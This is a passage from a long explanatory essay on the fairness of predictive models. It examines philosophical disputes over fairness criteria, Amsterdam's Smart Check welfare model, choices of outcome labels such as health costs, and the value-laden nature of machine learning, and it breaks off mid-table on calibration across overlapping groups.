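Defenders of calibration can reply that the corrected model might be well calibrated to actual reoffending, which is what a judge wants to know. Long himself says that COMPAS scores are miscalibrated if policing is biased and judges treat the scores as the risk of reoffending.

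Castro also rejects counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about someone would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. An employer may fairly require Spanish for an internship if all applicants had the opportunity to learn it. Yet an applicant who fails the language test might have passed if he had been Hispanic, in which case rejecting him would violate counterfactual fairness.

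Castro concludes that we should also judge the rule a model is meant to apply. "Detain those whom the police would arrest again" may be an unjust rule even if a court applies it evenly. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green calls for a similar move from formal to substantive fairness. Castro still finds the criteria useful as warnings. If a calibrated model has unequal false positive rates, the groups differ in some underlying way, and it is a serious concern if the model puts more burdens on the group that is already worse off.

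### What still divides the philosophers

These arguments have weakened both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Hedden, Long, Hellman and Castro all deny that unequal false positive rates are enough to make a model unfair. To show that COMPAS is unfair, a critic who accepts their arguments must also appeal to the harm of detention, the source of the disparity or the quality of the arrest records. Northpointe's defence is also incomplete, since even Hedden and Long, who favour calibration, don't think it is sufficient for fairness.

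Some of the remaining disagreement is about which facts count. Long judges a procedure by the risks a decision maker can estimate, while Grant also gives weight to facts about people that the decision maker can't see. A bank can adopt Long's standard and still owe a reliable but poor applicant a chance to provide better evidence, so the two views are closer in practice than in theory. They conflict when no better evidence is available and the bank must decide whether to use different thresholds.

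Philosophers also disagree about responsibility for injustice that began elsewhere. If biased policing makes black defendants look riskier, Hedden can call the predictor fair and blame the police or the court, while Lazar and Stone hold its users partly responsible. More accurate measurements could show how much the policing distorts the scores, but deciding what the court should do also requires a view about how far people must go to avoid passing on an injustice they did not cause.

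Finally, it is unclear whether equality between groups matters apart from how well off their members are. Buijsman's method would rule out a policy that made error rates equal but left the worst-off poorer. Someone who thinks that unequal treatment is wrong in itself could accept some loss of welfare to end it, and an example with coins would not show that she was mistaken.

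## What happened when Amsterdam had to choose a criterion?

Amsterdam's welfare department had to choose a criterion while these arguments continued. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and data in January 2023, and the city handed over its documents at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is the fullest account of the results. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests for officials to run and got back totals for each group. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall pattern.

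### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the money may arrive late. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story first published by MIT Technology Review, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

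Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back.

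The model used 15 features of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and proxies for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and its outcome label was whether a city employee had decided after each one that the case had been worth investigating. The city flagged applications that the model scored above 0.56.

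If the score were a true probability, 0.56 would be the best threshold for someone who thought a needless investigation was about 1.27 times as bad as a missed case (0.56 ÷ 0.44).

### The first model's figures

Lighthouse Reports gives four figures for the first version of the model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The false negative rates in the last row follow from those four figures.

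| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who looks worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% | Dutch, if being missed is a harm |

As with COMPAS, the group with the higher false positive rate, here non-Dutch applicants, has the lower false discovery rate. A flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong than a flagged non-Dutch applicant, but among applicants who had done nothing wrong, Dutch applicants were much less likely to be flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

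The last row shows that the model missed a larger share of the Dutch applicants with something to investigate. The city wanted early checks to save people from debt, and if they do, the applicants whom the model misses don't get that benefit. An official who accepted this reasoning could have used the row to argue that the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

### Equal shares of wrongly flagged people

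The city decided to equalise the third row, the wrongly flagged share of each group. Investigating people without cause harms them, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It also thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions and reflected too little of the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

These are decent moral reasons, but they don't explain why the burden should be divided by the number of people in the whole group. That number includes people whose applications did contain something to investigate, and who therefore could not be wrongly flagged. The larger their share of a group, the better the group looks on this measure.

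We can calculate the size of the effect from the table. Wrongly flagged people were 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. Dividing 13.70 by 25.86 shows that 53.0% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so their base rate was about 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 ÷ 43.88) gives 40.3%, so their base rate was about 60%.

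Suppose the city had met its criterion exactly, with 15% of each group wrongly flagged. An applicant with nothing to investigate would have faced these risks:

- Dutch: 15 ÷ 53.0 = 28%
- Non-Dutch: 15 ÷ 40.3 = 37%

Under a model that the city counted as perfectly fair, an honest non-Dutch applicant would then have faced about 1.3 times the risk of an honest Dutch applicant. She might reasonably ask why she should face a higher risk because other non-Dutch applicants had made more mistakes on their forms.

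The city could answer that needless investigations also hurt people who are never investigated. If these investigations make a whole community afraid to apply for help, it makes sense to equalise the number per head across communities. The city would need separate evidence and argument to support this claim about who bears the harm.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's own developers, shows that the choice between three criteria can depend on a single answer. It adopts the Fairness Tree from the Aequitas toolkit. A user who has decided to compare errors, trusts the labels and considers the intervention punitive must then choose which people they are most concerned about. The tree recommends the wrongly flagged share if they choose everyone, the false discovery rate if they choose the people flagged, and the false positive rate if they choose the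 people who should have been left alone.

Data scientists at the City of Amsterdam used the same tree for a model that helps prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. They too regarded investigations as a burden that the city should impose only when necessary, so they chose equal false positive rates. They wrote that if neighbours report two residents and neither has an illegal rental, both should run the same risk of an investigation. Welfare applicants who had done nothing wrong could have demanded the same, but the city's welfare team chose a different criterion, although it started from much the same concern.

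The handbook recommends the share when little is known about the people a model did not flag, because calculating it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. A false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged people with nothing to investigate, which a welfare office seldom knows. But the false discovery rate is just as easy to calculate as the share, so convenience could not have settled the choice between them.

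The choice between the share wrongly flagged and the false positive rate may also have mattered less in live use than in these figures. Base rates of 47% and 60% are unlikely to be typical of all welfare applicants. They resemble the training data, where more than half the cases had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. If the true base rates were 5% and 10%, wrongly flagging 15% of each group would give false positive rates of 15.8% and 16.7%, a difference few people would object to.

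### Reweighting, and what it had to cost

The first model was biased by the city's own criterion. The share wrongly flagged was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. It was 14% higher for men than for women.

The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and the label, so there was less basis for the model to use features correlated with non-Western nationality to predict that a case was worth investigating.

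The correction made the Western and non-Western shares almost equal on the old data, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, the city had corrected only for nationality, and the disparity between men and women remained. Parents looking after children full-time had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. A spokesperson later said the city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

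The gap in false discovery rates also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports presents it as a mathematical certainty that reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another. The impossibility theorems don't prove this, because a model far from meeting any of the criteria can often move closer to several at once.

The first model could have done so. Suppose the city had cancelled a random quarter of its flags for non-Dutch applicants:

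| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Four gaps shrink and none grows. This would have been a poor policy because it misses more cases and treats people differently by nationality, which may well be illegal. But narrowing the gaps worsens detection, not another fairness criterion.

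Lighthouse Reports also sometimes calls the wrongly flagged share a false positive rate, including in its argument about trade-offs. The difference matters there because the theorems concern the rate. The wrongly flagged share is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate. If a model flags 40% of each group and 35% of the flags are wrong in each, then 14% of each group is wrongly flagged, whatever the base rates. So a model can meet the city's criterion along with demographic parity and predictive parity. With the base rates in Amsterdam's figures, such a model would still have unequal false positive rates, of 26% and 35%.

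These names are easy to mix up. The city's handbook mistakenly gives the formula for precision as the formula for equalised odds, so a team that followed it would be testing for predictive parity.

### The 2023 pilot

Before the pilot, the city described the project in a public register of government algorithms. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged better than staff which applications to investigate. Until then, the city had tried the model only on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. In the summer of 2023 it ran the model on new ones, nearly 1,600 in all. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, the register from April to July.)

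The disparities returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and it was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

This happened partly because more than half the training cases had the label, which led the model to predict it far too often. Suppose that half the training cases and 7% of new applications were worth investigating, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. A new application with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. To keep the same balance between needless investigations and missed cases, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and would have been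 easy to raise.

The reversal is harder to explain. A correction fitted to past cases can overshoot on new ones, and chance may also have played a part. If half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the city wrongly flagged 18.3% of them and 15% of the men, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the two or three usually needed to rule out chance.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced them during the pilot, which would leave only earlier applicants for comparison. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

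In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024. A project overview on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says the pilot gave positive results on the chosen metrics and that the council's concerns ended the project. This account is hard to reconcile with Groot Wassink's explanation.

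### Which failures were about values?

The failures can be sorted by whether people with different values would have agreed on them. A supporter of equal false positive rates, a supporter of equal precision and an official who cared only about money would all have rejected a model that caused more investigations without finding more problems. The poor fit between the training data and new applicants was also an empirical failure, and better data or a higher threshold might have fixed some of it.

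The reversal was also an empirical failure, because the model did not do what its designers had predicted. But calling it unfair depended on the city's criterion. If the city had chosen equal false discovery rates, it would have worried that the first model was unfair to Dutch applicants, for whom the flags were less reliable, and it might not have reweighted the data as it did. No pilot could have shown which of the two criteria was right.

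The labels don't fit neatly on either side. The city admitted that its staff had labelled cases partly by subjective interpretation. More consistent labelling would have helped, but someone also had to decide how serious a problem must be to be worth investigating. If caseworkers had been too quick to see problems in non-Dutch applicants' files, the base rate of 60% was too high and some flags counted as correct were wrong. Correcting the labels would then change all the non-Dutch figures in the first table except the share flagged.

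Stopping the pilot was a value judgement too. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Instead the city went back to its caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, as the model had been in the pilot.

Amsterdam still had respectable reasons to stop. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and a model that is no better than the staff is a poor reason to spend more. Someone might also think a city needs a stronger justification for introducing a new source of bias than for leaving an old one in place. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but had postponed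 it several times by June 2025.

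## Are there values in a model before anyone considers fairness?

Amsterdam's data scientists decided what their model should predict and which records it should learn from before they compared any groups. Every team that builds a predictive model makes such decisions. Some are purely technical, but others depend on what the team or its employer wants the model to do, and for whom.

### From a goal to a prediction

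Organisations seldom start with a prediction problem. A bank, for example, wants good customers, and someone has to turn that goal into a quantity a computer can estimate from the bank's records. Data scientists call this step problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into three main decisions: what to predict, what information to use, and which cases to make predictions about.

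In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how one company did this. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm with a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

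The staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers have different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, which left too little data to learn from. Market research suggested that a credit score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the team changed the task to predicting whose score was above 500. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Many were in the 476 to 525 range, which includes scores on both sides of 500. For that range, the best models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

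Both versions of the task were supposed to measure lead quality, but they would have treated people differently. Matching gives almost everyone a chance of reaching a dealer, including people with low credit scores, if dealers have financed similar people before. It also reproduces the dealers' past preferences, along with any prejudice in them. The credit-score version might introduce dealers to applicants they would otherwise have ignored, but it excludes everyone with a score below 500. Passi and Barocas think it far from obvious which concern is more serious. Nobody at CarCorp debated the question, and the team changed the task because of the data it had, so a choice can matter morally even if nobody makes it for a moral reason.

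Some problem formulations are objectionable however well the model works. Many American colleges calculate how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote an example in which a college takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have paid a poor student's full tuition and splits it among four wealthier students, who pay the rest of their tuition themselves. The college gains an extra $240,000 over four years, and a more accurate model would only make it better at diverting aid in this way.

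*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that putting a goal into numbers can force people to be clear about what they want, but can also promote some goals over others. The college's calculation, for example, has no term for educating poor students.

### Costs as a label for health

The best-known case of a badly chosen outcome label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex conditions. To find the patients who would benefit most, many used models that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss one such model, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in a study published in 2019. They report that only 18% of the patients the model picked out were black, although black Americans have worse health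 on average. Less had been spent on black patients than on white patients with similar needs, because black patients had less access to care. As a result, black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 worth of care a year. One has good insurance and a clinic nearby, and gets 90% of the care she needs. The other gets 60%. Their costs are $9,000 and $6,000, so a programme for people who cost at least $8,000 takes only the first. A person with the first patient's access to care would qualify by needing about $8,900 worth of care a year, but a person with the second patient's access would have to need about $13,300 worth.

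As in the earlier example of unequal arrests, comparing the predictions with the label would not expose the problem. Passi and Barocas point out that performance figures can't reveal errors in the training data if the test data has the same errors.

The factual assumption that costs reflect needs was false. Anyone who wanted to help the sickest patients would have rejected cost as the label on learning this. But an insurer that mainly wanted to save money might knowingly have kept it, since the patients with the highest costs may offer the largest savings. No health data could show which aim is right. Even if the model predicted need, a hospital would still have to choose between the sickest patients and those whom a programme could help most, because they are not always the same people.

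### What the number measures

Jacobs and Wallach think many unfair models result from a mismatch between what people want to measure and what they actually measure. To find such mismatches, they borrow two tests from psychology and the social sciences. One is reliability, which requires a measure to give similar results for similar cases. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

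A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, six of which are in the table.

| Aspect | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's rating jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Arrests include innocent people and leave out undetected crimes |
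| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low rating |
| Discriminant validity | Does it vary with something it shouldn't? | Health costs depend on access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts? | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers expect of the thing measured? | Poverty goes with bad health, but students from rich families often have low incomes and good health |

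The seventh aspect is the consequences of using the measure, including its effects on society, and assessing them explicitly requires a moral judgement. The other six are mainly empirical, although an auditor can misapply them. For example, COMPAS would probably agree well with other tools that predict arrests, but that wouldn't show that any of them measures crime. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that people use as judges.

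Values also affect what people want to measure. Even the right way to measure someone's height depends on the purpose, since a furniture designer may want to include shoes, or to use sitting height for a person in a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish two kinds of dispute. People who agree on what "need" means can still disagree about how to measure it, and evidence can help them. If they mean different things by the word, their dispute is about values. Jacobs and Wallach think the debate over fairness criteria is mostly of this second kind, and that stating it in mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

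### What counts as a group

A team also has to decide what the categories in its data stand for. Amsterdam compared "Western" with "non-Western" nationalities, so someone had to decide which nationalities belonged in each group. For sex and race, there is a deeper dispute about whether they can be separated from the characteristics associated with them.

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this as a diagram with two paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through choice of department. He treats the direct path as discrimination. Measuring it means imagining that everyone applies to the same department, say mathematics,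 and then changing only the sex on the application form. This requires modularity, the ability to change one link in the diagram without disturbing the others.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the diagram treats sex as a bodily trait, like shoe size, that causes things outside itself. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If women's choice of subjects is one of these, then holding it fixed removes part of what the researcher wanted to study. They conclude that a debate about fairness between groups has to start with an account of what makes up each group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) builds on their work and suggests that asking what would have happened if someone were of another race may require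 an incoherent theory of race.

Naftali Weinberger and other philosophers defend the causal analysis of discrimination. One possible defence is that an experimenter doesn't have to change anybody's race, because she can send employers identical CVs under different names and compare their responses. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments contain the same mistake as the diagram, presumably because a name conveys much more than a single trait. But the experiment can still show that employers treat the two names differently, whatever race consists of.

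The Berkeley figures are compatible with either view of sex. Someone who accepts Pearl's diagram could still think the university unfair for offering so few places in the subjects women chose. Someone who rejects it could think the university owed applicants only an even-handed decision in the department they picked. A theory of what a group is may affect which comparison seems natural, but it doesn't determine what the university owes its applicants.

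### Models that are equally accurate

Even when a team has settled the label and the groups, the data often allow several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose the invented lender trains a second model, which relies on rent payments instead of length of employment. Each model wrongly flags 200 reliable payers in group A, but only 100 people are on both lists. If all the other counts match too, the two models have the same confusion matrix and therefore pass and fail the same group criteria. Yet they disagree about 200 reliable payers in group A, because each model flags 100 whom the other doesn't.

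The lender can't choose between the models on accuracy. It could toss a coin, but borrowers flagged only by the chosen model might feel entitled to a better reason. It could flag only the people whom both models flag, which would wrongly flag fewer reliable payers but miss more people who go on to miss payments. Or it could choose the model that uses information borrowers can more easily check and correct.

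Two equally accurate models can also differ in how they treat groups. Suppose a bank has 950 customers from a majority and 50 from a minority. One model predicts correctly for 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority, while another predicts correctly for 88% of each. Both are correct for 880 of the 1,000 customers, so a bank that looked only at overall accuracy would see no difference. Passi and Barocas note a similar opportunity earlier, when an employer chooses what to predict, because a different outcome may serve its business equally well and disadvantage one group less.

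### Mistakes and their costs

The philosopher Justin Biddle finds value-laden choices in at least six stages of making tools like COMPAS. Sterkenburg lists them in *Values in Machine Learning*: framing the problem, choosing data, balancing accuracy against explainability, choosing a conception of fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how much to disclose. One could accept the whole list and still think that the learning itself is neutral. On this view, people bring their values to the choice of task, and the computer then simply finds the pattern that best fits the data.

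This is a version of the value-free ideal, the view that non-epistemic values should play no part in drawing conclusions from evidence. Its defenders have always allowed such values to influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers.

The most influential objection is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson adapts Rudner's example of a buckle, which engineers should demand more evidence is sound if it is for a seat belt than for a pair of trousers. Heather Douglas took up the argument in 2000, and has stressed that scientists must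 consider the effects of their errors because other people treat their statements as authoritative.

The argument can be stated exactly for a predictive model. Let r be the estimated probability that a person has the outcome, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss.

1. If the model flags the person, the expected cost is (1 − r) × F.
2. If it doesn't, the expected cost is r × M.
3. Flagging is better when r × M is greater than (1 − r) × F, which means when r is greater than F/(F + M).

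If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Across both groups, the invented lender has 700 people with a score of 0.6, 500 with a score of 0.4 and 800 with a score of 0.1. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | People flagged | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss counts four times | Total cost if a false alarm counts four times |
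|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 580 | 80 | 900 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 280 | 280 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 2,800 | 700 |

A threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest mistakes, 560, but it isn't the cheapest in either of the last two columns. A lender that uses it because it is the most accurate treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, whether or not anyone there has thought about it.

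### Reporting probabilities instead

A natural reply is that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Philosophers usually trace this view to a 1956 paper by Richard Jeffrey, although Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey saw "great difficulties" in it. The lender's case seems to support the view. The borrowers' scores are the same in every row of the table, and a statistician could supply them without an opinion about costs. Northpointe's guide for practitioners divides the work similarly. COMPAS provides an assessment, and officials then interpret it and plan what to do.

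Rudner anticipated the reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 still accepts the hypothesis that 0.6 is the right degree of confidence, and could be wrong about that. Defenders of the ideal answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis. This may be true of a perfect reasoner who calculates confidence from the evidence, and Johnson allows that computers might come closer to this than scientists do. But the people who build a model have to choose its mathematical form and decide when its estimates are good enough to release. How good the estimates need to be depends partly on what others will do with them.

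Johnson also points out that the reply covers few of the systems in use, since most classify cases as well as estimating probabilities. In her example, a program that detects people might switch on the lights in an office, where 75% accuracy would be annoying but acceptable. In a self-driving car, the same program would have to be nearly perfect, and nobody would have time to read a probability before the car had to brake.

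Judgements about which errors are worse can also enter during training. The philosopher Koray Karaca, whose work Sterkenburg discusses, argues that social values shape a classifier when developers make some errors count more than others. Suppose the lender's developers count every missed payment four times. With a standard training method and a sufficiently flexible model, a borrower whose real risk is r will get a score of about 4r/(1 + 3r). The scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 then become 0.86, 0.73 and 0.31. Anyone who reads these scores as probabilities will overestimate the risks, because the scores include a judgement about which errors are worse. To report only probabilities, a statistician would have to undo the weighting first.

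Karaca thinks training that gives different types of error equal weight serves only predictive accuracy. Sterkenburg is less sure, because the aim of accuracy is compatible with more than one way to measure error. One measure might count wrong predictions, while another penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and a model that does better on one can do worse on the other.

### Johnson's arguments from underdetermination

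Johnson also has a more general argument, which starts from what philosophers call underdetermination, the fact that any set of data fits more than one conclusion. The lender's records fit the rule that people with short employment histories tend to miss payments, but they equally fit the rule that these people tend to miss payments only until next January. Choosing between such rules requires assumptions that go beyond the data.

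Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the qualities scientists should look for in a theory. A defender of the value-free ideal can say that machine learning needs only epistemic values like these. Johnson gives two arguments against this, both inspired by the philosopher Helen Longino.

Kuhn's list of values for choosing theories includes consistency with accepted theories. Some feminists prefer novel theories, because accepted ones have helped to sustain the oppression of women. Anyone who chooses either value over the other needs a reason, which Longino thinks will be partly political. Johnson argues similarly that a developer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one will probably have to appeal to what the program is for, which depends on social and political facts.

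The other argument is that epistemic values absorb the values of the society that applies them. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien at the same dose for both sexes, after trials that did not account for differences in metabolism. Two decades later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case.

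Accuracy is always measured over some set of cases, and someone has to decide how much each case counts. If a drug trial included few women, a dose that suited the men would look right for most participants, just as the bank's first model looked accurate despite failing half its minority customers. One could still say that the trials showed too little concern for truth, since a researcher who cared only about predicting the drug's effects accurately, in women as well as men, would have looked for the difference. But that aim already includes a decision that accuracy for women counts.

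### Sterkenburg's objection

In December 2025 Sterkenburg objected that the step from underdetermination to non-epistemic values is too quick. He distinguishes the trained model from the learning algorithm that produces it, and asks why people design the algorithm as they do. In his account, a learning algorithm combines a general learning rule with assumptions about a particular subject.

The assumptions needed to get from data to conclusions can be ordinary beliefs about the world. Sterkenburg's main example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues developed in 1989. They designed it on the assumption that a visual feature useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. They expected this assumption to help the program read new digits correctly, so they didn't need a political reason for it.

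The learning rule can have an epistemic justification too. A common rule is to pick, from a fixed class of models, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Statisticians have proved that if the class is simple enough and there are enough data, this rule will very probably find a model almost as accurate as the best one in the class. The proof's only assumption about the source of the data is that the training cases and the new cases come from it independently. Because this guarantee depends on the class being simple, a developer can want a simple class purely for the sake of accuracy.

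The guarantee is limited, because even the best model in the class may be bad. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning algorithm does well in every possible situation, so a designer always has to assume something about the situation at hand. The philosopher Ravit Dotan uses these theorems to argue that non-epistemic values are natural candidates for guiding that assumption. Sterkenburg replies that beliefs about the subject can guide it. He also considers David Hume's worry that nothing can ultimately justify our expectation that the future will resemble the past. If so, he says, social values can't justify it either.

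Yet Sterkenburg agrees that non-epistemic considerations always enter in practice. LeCun's team couldn't train the program to minimise the number of misread digits directly, because the training method needs a smoother measure of error, so they used squared differences instead. Their examples came from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, and the program failed on some handwriting styles missing from the training set. Theorists assume that old and new cases come from the same source partly because this makes the mathematics easier, but the assumption can be false, as it was in Amsterdam's pilot.

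Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience is a value in the way equality is. There is a good case for separating the two, since a developer who squares the errors to make the calculation possible hasn't taken a position on justice. But a choice made for convenience can still affect who suffers from a model's mistakes, as it might have at CarCorp, and those people can ask for a moral justification. So Johnson seems right that models used on people are value-laden, even if her argument from underdetermination doesn't establish it. The harm mistakes cause and the choice of what to predict support that conclusion better.

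Researchers' choice of tests also affects which methods count as accurate. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, trace this in the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A deep learning program's success in the 2012 ImageNet image classification contest drew researchers to the method. It also led them to test models more often with large amounts of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Dotan and Milli argue that this favours organisations with plenty of both and harms privacy and the environment. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, identifies 67 values in influential machine learning papers, the most common being performance. The results of such tests can be correct, but deciding that these tests matter is a further judgement.

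### Separating legitimate from illegitimate values

If every model used on people is value-laden, a critic has to say which values are out of place and why. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes five approaches:

- judging the values themselves, for example by welcoming equality and excluding racism;
- judging their consequences, for example by allowing any value that doesn't reduce performance;
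- restricting the role that values may play in reasoning;
- requiring choices to meet standards that other people expect;
- requiring the whole system in which the research takes place to meet certain conditions.

Judging the values themselves is difficult when people disagree about them. It may be easier to agree on limits to their role, as Douglas proposes. She allows values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as direct reasons for accepting or rejecting a claim. The lender could lower its threshold to 0.2 because missed payments are expensive, but it couldn't raise a man's estimated risk just because it would rather not lend to people like him. People with very different morals could accept this rule, since it forbids wishful thinking by anyone. The rule is harder to apply to weighted training, where the importance given to each kind of mistake changes the scores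 themselves. It also does little to restrict the choice of label, because an insurer that predicts costs instead of needs isn't distorting any evidence.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes judging these approaches by whether they lead to models that are adequate for their purpose in a particular setting. The idea comes from the philosopher Wendy Parker's work on scientific models. A model has to suit its users, the method and the background circumstances as well as represent its subject accurately. One example is a tool that rates the sentiment of academic job applicants' CVs. It counts "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and a plain statement of interest in a software job as neutral. Even if it measures sentiment accurately, it may disadvantage applicants from some cultures. The paper therefore rejects the view that any value is acceptable as long as performance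 doesn't suffer.

Applying this test requires knowing the model's purpose. A model of health costs may be adequate for planning an insurer's budget but inadequate for deciding which patients get extra care. According to the paper, some purposes are unacceptable however well a model serves them. But people can also have different purposes that are all respectable. CarCorp wanted to keep its clients, the dealers wanted customers they could finance, and the applicants wanted a car. A model that was adequate for one of these purposes might have been inadequate for another, and the test doesn't determine which purpose should take priority.

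## What does a score say about a person, and who gives it that meaning?

A model's purpose depends partly on the people who read its output, since a judge or a loan officer has to turn a number into a belief about somebody. Defenders of calibration within groups, such as Hedden, think it makes this step safer, because a score of 0.6 then means the same thing no matter who is being scored. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration cannot guarantee this. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some and not for others.

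Suppose that 100 people have a score of 0.6, and that 60 of them have the outcome.

| Group | People with a score of 0.6 | Number with the outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Men | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Parents | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| People without children | 50 | 40 | 80% |

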